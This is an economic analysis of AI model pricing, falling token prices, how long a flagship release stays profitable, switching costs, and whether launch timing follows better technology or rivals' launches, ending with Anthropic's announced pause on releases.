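Ramp's index of what businesses actually pay reflects both effects. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price per million tokens fell 41 percent, from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68. Businesses would have to buy 69 percent more tokens to keep spending level, and Ramp doubts that volume will grow that much. These averages are far below the list price of any flagship. One likely reason is that AI companies charge much less for text that a model has recently processed, and businesses tend to send the same long documents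 and instructions repeatedly.

OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices in the month before that letter, but customers were also choosing cheaper models. Ramp attributes the growth in volume mainly to relatively cheap models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and the Claude Sonnet series, while frontier models such as Opus, Fable and Sol had 45 percent of tokens. A business that moves half its work from a model that costs $2 per million tokens to one that costs $0.40 lowers its average price by 40 percent, even if neither model's price changes.

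The makers have also cut prices on their top models. Fable 5.2 is priced 20 percent lower per token than Fable 5 was five months earlier. If the new version costs as much to run as the old one, and the old one had an 85 percent gross margin, the margin falls only to about 81 percent. But gross profit on the same volume falls by 24 percent, so the model takes longer to pay back its cost.

Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, argues that token prices are the wrong comparison because a model with the most expensive tokens can complete a task at the lowest cost. Opus 4.8 had one of the highest prices per token, but Rolfes judged it the best model for the money. It finished a representative business task to a fixed standard of quality for about $2.56.

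A weak model can cost more per finished job than a strong one if it fails often. Suppose an attempt costs $2.50 on a strong model that succeeds 95 percent of the time and $0.80 on a weak one that succeeds 25 percent of the time. On average, a finished job costs $2.63 on the strong model and $3.20 on the weak one, not counting the cost of paying someone to find the failures. The developer can keep charging more for the strong model as long as the difference in reliability lasts. However, Anthropic launched Opus 5 on 24 July, four days after Rolfes published. Opus 4.8 may have kept its advantage over cheap models for months, but Anthropic itself was now selling a better model.

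### How long the price premium lasts

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. A new flagship is its maker's leading model for about two months, so it has perhaps two more before an open model matches it. The hypothetical release that costs $2 billion and earns $0.5 billion of gross profit a month would only just break even in those four months.

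OpenRouter's figures for October 2026 suggest that many customers still pay extra for closed models. Open-weight models processed most of the tokens, but closed models accounted for 72 percent of the spending. Closed models cost about 6.2 times as much per token, which implies that they handled about 29 percent of the tokens.

This premium could have risen from 4.3 times in January without benefiting the makers of closed models. The same rise would appear if closed prices stayed level and open ones fell by 31 percent, or if developers sent only their hardest work to expensive models such as Fable and moved everything else to open ones. In the second case, makers of closed models would be charging more per token for a shrinking share of the work.

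OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop among suppliers, so they probably use open models more than most companies do. In July, 6.1 percent of the businesses in Ramp's data that use AI paid for platforms that provide access to open models, up 0.2 percentage points from June. Ramp had found earlier that these platforms' growth had not yet noticeably reduced spending on OpenAI and Anthropic.

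Falling prices limit how long an old model can stay profitable, even when customers are happy with it. Suppose a company must match Nicolas's tenfold yearly fall in the price of a given ability to keep its customers, while the number of tokens it sells and the cost of serving each token stay the same. The model stops earning anything when its price per token falls to that serving cost.

| Gross margin at launch | Months until the price reaches the serving cost | Total gross profit, in months of profit at the launch rate |
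|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 8.4 | 3.1 |
| 85% | 9.9 | 3.5 |

A higher launch margin gives a model longer before its price falls to its costs, but its total profit equals only two to three and a half months of early profit. Real models probably do better, because few customers compare prices constantly and better software makes old models cheaper to run too. On OpenRouter, a typical version that kept losing half its share every twelve weeks would earn a total of about four months' worth of early sales if total spending did not grow.

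Nicolas's estimate of a tenfold fall in a year means that the price of a given ability halves in about three and a half months. Anthropic's prices fell faster in at least one case, when Opus 5 came close to Fable 5 at half the price six and a half weeks after Fable 5's launch.

### Testing, switching and retirement

Changing models takes work even when a business stays with the same supplier. The business has to check that its software still behaves properly, and a model that is better on average can be worse at the one task the business cares about.

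Suppose those checks cost $30,000 each time. If Anthropic released a flagship every nine weeks, a customer that adopted every one would spend about $173,000 a year on testing. Anthropic has about 10,000 customers that spend between $100,000 and $1 million a year. For one near the bottom of that range, testing would cost about 1.7 times as much as the AI, so it would make sense to skip most releases.

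Because customers are slow to switch, an old model keeps earning after better ones appear, but a new model sells more slowly in its first weeks, when it has the fewest rivals. If a company releases often and its older models earn lower margins, it loses more from the slower sales of new models than it gains from the longer sales of old ones. FutureSearch thinks the newest models earn the lower margins, in which case slow switching would help the company.

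PitchBook argues that moving to a different supplier is usually harder, especially for companies that have built Claude Code into their own systems. Its argument mainly concerns customers with contracts worth more than $1 million a year, and Anthropic had more than 1,900 customers spending above that level at the end of September.

Those customers also have the most to gain from leaving. A company that spends $10 million a year on Claude would save $5 million by moving to an equally good model at half the price. If the move cost $2 million, it would pay for itself in less than five months. About 250 of Anthropic's customers spend that much. They are in the best position to ask for a discount instead, and contractual discounts are part of the $600 million that Anthropic reported.

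A company can also end a model's earning life by withdrawing it. Keeping an old model on sale ties up chips, because the model has to stay loaded and ready to respond. If a large model needs at least 1,000 chips to respond promptly, at $2 per chip per hour, keeping it available costs about $1.5 million a month. Once monthly sales fall below that, the company loses money by keeping it on sale. When chips are scarce, it makes sense to withdraw the model well before then, because the chips could earn more running a newer one.

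How a company retires a model affects how its sales appear to end. When Google redirects requests from Gemini 4 Argon to its successor, Argon's sales will drop to zero in a day, although most of its customers will probably stay with Google and pay the same price. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT but kept selling it to developers, so its sales can decline gradually.

Retiring a model can also lose its maker customers. Customers who have to test a replacement anyway can test a rival's model alongside it for little extra money, so retirement gives them an occasion to leave that they might otherwise never have had.

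### The sales curves that would settle the matter

Whether a typical release pays back its cost can depend on where in the "more than 80 percent" range the actual share falls. If the older models' sales kept falling at the same steady percentage as in the first table, their remaining lifetime sales would equal about 18 months of revenue at the first-quarter rate for a share of 80 percent, about 10 months for 85 percent, and about 6 months for 90 percent.

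A release that costs $2 billion and has a 60 percent gross margin, for example, needs about $3.3 billion of lifetime sales to repay its cost. If it sells $0.3 billion a month at first, its lifetime sales would be $5.4 billion at the slowest of those three rates of decline, $3 billion at the middle one and $1.8 billion at the fastest. The slowest decline comfortably repays the cost, the middle one falls slightly short, and the fastest recovers little more than half.

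Monthly revenue for each model, from launch to withdrawal, would replace these guesses with a measured rate of decline. Anthropic's figures combine models at several price levels, and a cheap model may lose revenue much more slowly than a flagship. The monthly figures would also need adjusting for price cuts, since a model whose revenue falls by a fifth after a 20 percent price cut is still used as much as before.

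A second set of curves would track the customers who were using a model on the day its successor launched. The company could report their monthly spending on the old model and on its newer ones, and how many had stopped buying altogether. If their total spending held steady while the old model's sales collapsed, the release would have mostly moved existing revenue to the new models. If total spending fell until each new launch and then recovered, customers would be staying only because of the releases.

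## Whether releases follow better technology or rivals' launches

A company may launch a model because its researchers have finished something better, or because a rival has just launched and customers might leave. The reason affects whether the release pays back its cost, because a better model can bring in new spending, while an answer to a rival mostly protects existing sales. Companies rarely explain their timing and have an interest in how outsiders see it, so launch dates, benchmark scores and prices are better evidence than executives' statements.

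### A test for a single launch

Four facts help show whether a release follows better technology or a rival's launch: how much more capable the model is than its maker's previous one, whether it uses a new base model, how recently a rival launched, and how the price changed.

A company can change a price in an afternoon and move a launch date by a few weeks. Further post-training usually takes a month or more, and a new base model takes many months. A rival's launch three weeks earlier can therefore explain a new model's date and price, but hardly anything about the model itself. A large gain in capability points to better technology, whenever the model comes out. A small gain at a lower price, a few days after a rival's launch, looks like a response to that launch.

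The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough measure of the gain. It combines the results of more than fifty tests into one score per model, and only the differences between scores are meaningful, according to Globaia. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about two points every eight weeks. Epoch recalculates all the scores as it adds models and tests, which is probably why GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in September 2026 and 169 in November, and why the gains for the last three models below are approximate.

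| Launch | Points gained on the maker's previous flagship | Gain expected at 14 points a year | Days since a rival's flagship | New base model | Price per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 17 | Possibly | Up 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 0 | Not known | Unchanged |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 0 | Not known | Subscribers only at launch |
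| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | About 4 | 2.1 | 2 | Very probably | Up 150% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | About 7 | 2.6 | 27 | Not known | Down 20% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | About 5 | 2.9 | 8 | Not known | Down 20% |

All six launches beat the trend, but they were prominent ones, and quieter launches did worse. GPT-5.1 scored 0.4 points below GPT-5, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3 points above GPT-5.3-Codex, and Claude Opus 4.7 gained one point in ten weeks.

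### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it scored 153.1 points on the index, taking first place from OpenAI. On 1 December Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. He told employees to put off plans such as advertising in ChatGPT and work on the models instead, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. GPT-5.2 came out ten days later. Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier (Goldman, 2025).

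OpenAI can't have built the model in response to Google, although the release date looks like a response. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters that the company had been building it for many months, and that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came out that week (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Simo had an obvious reason to say this, but customers such as Notion, Shopify and Zoom had also been testing the model for several weeks. This is stronger evidence, because it means OpenAI had finished the model before the code red and perhaps before Gemini 3 came out.

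The other facts are also consistent with better technology prompting the release of GPT-5.2. The model gained 3.7 points in a month, about three times the trend. Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice president for training research, said the improvements included pretraining. OpenAI charged $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens, according to TestingCatalog, up from $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5.1. A company rushing to win customers back would more likely have kept its price the same.

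GPT-5.2 only drew level with Gemini 3 Pro, though, scoring 153.3 points to Gemini's 153.1. OpenAI regained a clear lead with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 155.1 and cost twelve times as much per token as GPT-5.2.

The code red probably brought the launch forward by a few weeks at most. Its larger effect was to delay other work, including advertising. If advertising earned what Sevilla and colleagues estimate, each month of delay would cost OpenAI $0.2 billion to $1.3 billion once the business was running at full size. Altman accepted that cost to protect ChatGPT. Gemini 3 then did less damage than he had feared, and OpenAI expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.

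### Launches on the same day

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other, according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) describes both companies as aiming beyond programming at a wider range of professional work. Both models beat the trend. Neither company can have built its model in response to the other's.

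One company could have heard about the other's plans and moved its date, but coincidence is also a reasonable explanation for the same-day launches. If each company launches a flagship about every eight weeks, or 40 working days, and ignores the other, any one OpenAI launch has roughly a 1 in 40 chance of falling on the same day as one of Anthropic's. Over OpenAI's nine flagships since August 2025, the chance of at least one match is about one in five. The Super Bowl, three days later, also gave both companies the same deadline. OpenAI advertised its Codex app there, and Anthropic ran a campaign promising to keep Claude free of advertising, according to Sacra.

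All the launch dates together are better evidence than one coincidence. OpenAI's nine flagships came a median of 8 days after the latest flagship from Anthropic or Google. A randomly timed launch in the same period would have come about 25 days after a rival's. Anthropic's launches came a median of 38 days after the latest from OpenAI or Google, which is later than chance would predict.

Anthropic launched Opus 4.1 two days before OpenAI launched GPT-5, and Fable 5.1 two days before GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's timing therefore looks tied to its rivals', though the dates can't show who was reacting to whom. Two days is hardly enough time for OpenAI to prepare a launch, so Anthropic might have heard that one was coming and gone first.

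Of eight OpenAI models, the four released within eight days after a rival's flagship gained an average of 3.5 points over their predecessors, while the four released later gained 1.5. These results show no sign that OpenAI rushed out weak models to answer its rivals, since we would then expect the smallest gains soonest after a rival's launch. But eight launches are too few to prove much, and each score is uncertain by a couple of points.

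### Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 less than two weeks after Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon. Google at first gave Carbon only to selected cybersecurity teams, and most developers who wanted a Gemini 4 model had to use the older Argon, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Ordinary customers could buy Fable 5.2 before they could buy Carbon.

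Of the six launches, Fable 5.2 is the clearest case of better technology. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave it a score of 174, against the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 had been two points behind Astra in September, so Anthropic gained about 7 points in ten weeks, more than two and a half times the trend. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models had improved at about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15 before, on Anthropic's own version of the index. That rate would bring 5.5 points in ten weeks, so the gain was only a little faster than the company's recent pace.

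Anthropic also cut the price by 20 percent, possibly in response to competition or because its costs fell. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic promises output up to 30 percent faster than before. If the same chips can serve 30 percent more tokens, the cost of each token falls by 23 percent, and gross margin rises slightly despite the price cut. This is the favourable case, because faster replies to one customer do not always mean more tokens per chip.

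Eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and cut its price by 20 percent, to the same $8 and $40 per million tokens, as Willison (2026) notes in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*. OpenAI had been working on the model for longer than eight days. The developer Theo Browne had tried it and sent the company a letter of complaints before the release. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 on the index, which puts it about 5 points above GPT-6 Astra.

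Price is the one thing OpenAI could easily have changed that week. The match is suggestive, but the two companies were already pricing alike, with both flagships previously at $10 and $50. OpenAI also cut its price for cached input, which is text the model has recently processed, from $1 to $0.40 per million tokens, still twice what Anthropic charges.

In each of these cases, the company must have finished or nearly finished its model before the rival launched. A company in that position can choose its release date, and a rival's launch makes waiting riskier because customers have a new reason to leave. Better technology explains why these models existed, and competition probably explains part of their timing and pricing.

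### How small steps make a fast trend

Between August 2025 and June 2026, the record on the index rose seven times. The gains ranged from 0.3 to 3.2 points and together took the record from 150 to 162.5, or about 15 points a year.

Most of these steps are hard to detect by comparing a new model with the one before it, though the improvement over a year is clear. Epoch is 90 percent confident that GPT-5.5's true score lies between 156.4 and 161.5, a range wider than any step in the series.

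The pace of releases doesn't determine the pace of research. A laboratory that improves by 14 points a year could launch one model a year that is 14 points better, or six or seven models that are each about 2 points better than the last. With one launch a year, customers' model is on average 7 points behind the laboratory's best. With a launch every eight weeks, it is about 1 point behind. Frequent releases let the laboratory deliver and charge for the same research sooner, but it also pays for more launches.

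The best model on the market improves more often than any one company's best model, because companies take turns in the lead. According to Globaia, the lead has changed hands 12 times since March 2023.

### What one index misses

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 158.9 on the index in July 2026, barely above GPT-5.5's 158.7 in April. But Terra cost half as much, which for many customers is worth more than a couple of points.

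A model can also lead overall but trail in the work its buyers care about most. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 overall, with a record 170 in mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The overall lead gave programmers no reason to switch from Fable 5.1. Astra was also much faster than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that on a computer-use test, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6 percent, while Sol took 75 minutes and scored 65.7 percent.

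Whether a new model shows a gain can depend on the index used. Willison reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis at first gave GPT-6 Astra 61 points, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. After correcting errors in its answer keys and improving its grading, the firm found a gain of 4 points on the revised index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but found it bad at software engineering.

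An index score also leaves out the cost of a finished job. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, but Franzen reports that Fable finished coding tasks for an average of $6.72 at one setting, while Opus needed $12.82 at its highest setting for nearly the same score. When Anthropic's testers ran Fable at its highest setting, a task cost $44.70 and the model scored lower than at the next setting down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, doesn't find Fable appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

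A more efficient model can be a technical advance and still bring in less money. On a test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run, according to Newsroom America. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* attributes part of the improvement to the model's using fewer output tokens. A customer who pays by the token and does the same amount of work would pay OpenAI less than a third as much, so customers would have to do more than three times as much work to keep revenue level. However, OpenAI's costs also fall, and customers usually do more when a job becomes cheaper.

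High scores also don't guarantee that a model can do a paid job. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch set for an employee, not even the two at the top of the index.

### What launches did to sales

The Financial Times attributed OpenAI's 35 percent rise in annualised revenue to the July launch of GPT-5.6, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*.

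The rise took seven or eight weeks. OpenAI's revenue had been tripling every year, and at that rate it would have grown by about 17 percent over those weeks without the launch. Growth was slower at the start of 2026, so the launch might account for more than half of the rise, but nobody has published the monthly figures needed to calculate how much more.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also unremarkable by the launch test. It gained 2.4 points in eleven weeks, when the trend would have brought 3, and it did not set a record. Something other than raw capability probably helped the release. OpenAI launched two cheaper models alongside it, and by mid-August the cheapest, Luna, was the third most used model on OpenRouter, according to Sacra, while Anthropic's new Opus 5 was ninth. Anthropic had also withdrawn Fable 5 in June and restored it only eight days before GPT-5.6 went on general sale.

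Anthropic's sales growth slowed after two strong launches, Opus 5 in late July and Fable 5.1 at the start of September. Its annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, or about 18 percent a month, and then to $80 billion at the end of October, or about 7 percent a month.

Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on weaker models, saying that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and that OpenAI's Astra was an impressive rival. But Anthropic launched Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 4.8 in May, and its revenue grew 144 percent that quarter. Astra was on sale for only the last four weeks of the slow quarter. These dates rule out a quick effect, but Mowshowitz could still be right if companies take a few months to test alternatives before they move their work, since complaints from spring would then affect sales in late summer.

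Customers also leave for reasons unrelated to a model's quality. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing legal product, according to press reports cited by Sacra.

To show that a launch raised sales, a company would have to compare customers who could buy the new model with similar customers who could not. Companies usually launch for everyone on the same day, so there is no such comparison group. The closest thing to an experiment is Fable 5's suspension, when customers had no access to Anthropic's most capable public model for 19 days. The company's annualised revenue still rose 38 percent between May and July. That suggests a few weeks without the flagship did little harm, but Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the suspension, so few customers could have come to depend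 on it.

### Delays that companies chose

A company that holds back a model it could sell gives up revenue and risks losing customers, so its decision is some evidence of how much it expects to lose by waiting. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026 and still had it in limited release on 9 November, when Anthropic launched Fable 5.2. If Google had expected to lose many customers by reaching general sale second, it would have had a strong reason to hurry.

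Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (the work of making models behave as their makers intend). It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

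Postponing pretraining will do little harm at first, because it delays a model that Anthropic would not have sold for months. Six weeks of progress is 1.6 points on the index at the long-run trend and 3.3 points at Anthropic's recent pace, but the actual loss should be smaller because smaller-scale research continues. The delay may even help profits for a while, because Anthropic has been paying high short-term prices for extra computing, and chips that are not pretraining a model can serve customers.

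The pause on releases will affect sales sooner. Anthropic has launched a flagship model about every nine weeks, so the next one would have been due in the second week of January 2027.

These decisions are weaker evidence that a company can afford to wait than they first appear. Anthropic stopped three weeks after setting the record on the index and just after its stock-market listing, when it had plenty of cash. A company that trails its rivals might lose customers much faster. Anthropic may also have expected waiting to be expensive and chosen it anyway for safety.

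Sales could show whether waiting cost Anthropic much. At October's rate, Anthropic takes in about $20 billion a quarter. Suppose the pause leads it to skip one release that would have cost $2 billion, the figure for the imaginary company. At a gross margin of 85 percent, Anthropic comes out ahead if it loses less than about $2.4 billion of revenue, which is 12 percent of one quarter's sales or 3 percent of a year's. At a 65 percent margin, the limit is about 15 percent of a quarter's sales. Anthropic could therefore lose a lot of business for a few weeks and still come out ahead, but even a small loss would cost more than it saved if the customers never came back.

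Anthropic's revenue may well keep growing throughout the pause, so the loss has to be measured against what it would have sold without one. Its growth compared with OpenAI's and Google's would be a better guide, together with its share of business spending in Ramp's data and its share on OpenRouter. Fable 5.2's share will fall as it ages in any case, so the test is whether Anthropic's total share falls faster than it did between earlier launches, and whether it recovers when the next model arrives. If it does recover, the pause cost Anthropic little.

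If OpenAI and Google slow down as well, Anthropic's customers will have nothing better to move to and its share will hold up, so the comparison would not show what happens to a company that waits alone. By early December, no one had published sales for the period. The first full quarter of the pause, if it lasts that long, is January to March 2027, and Anthropic will report on it in the spring at the earliest.
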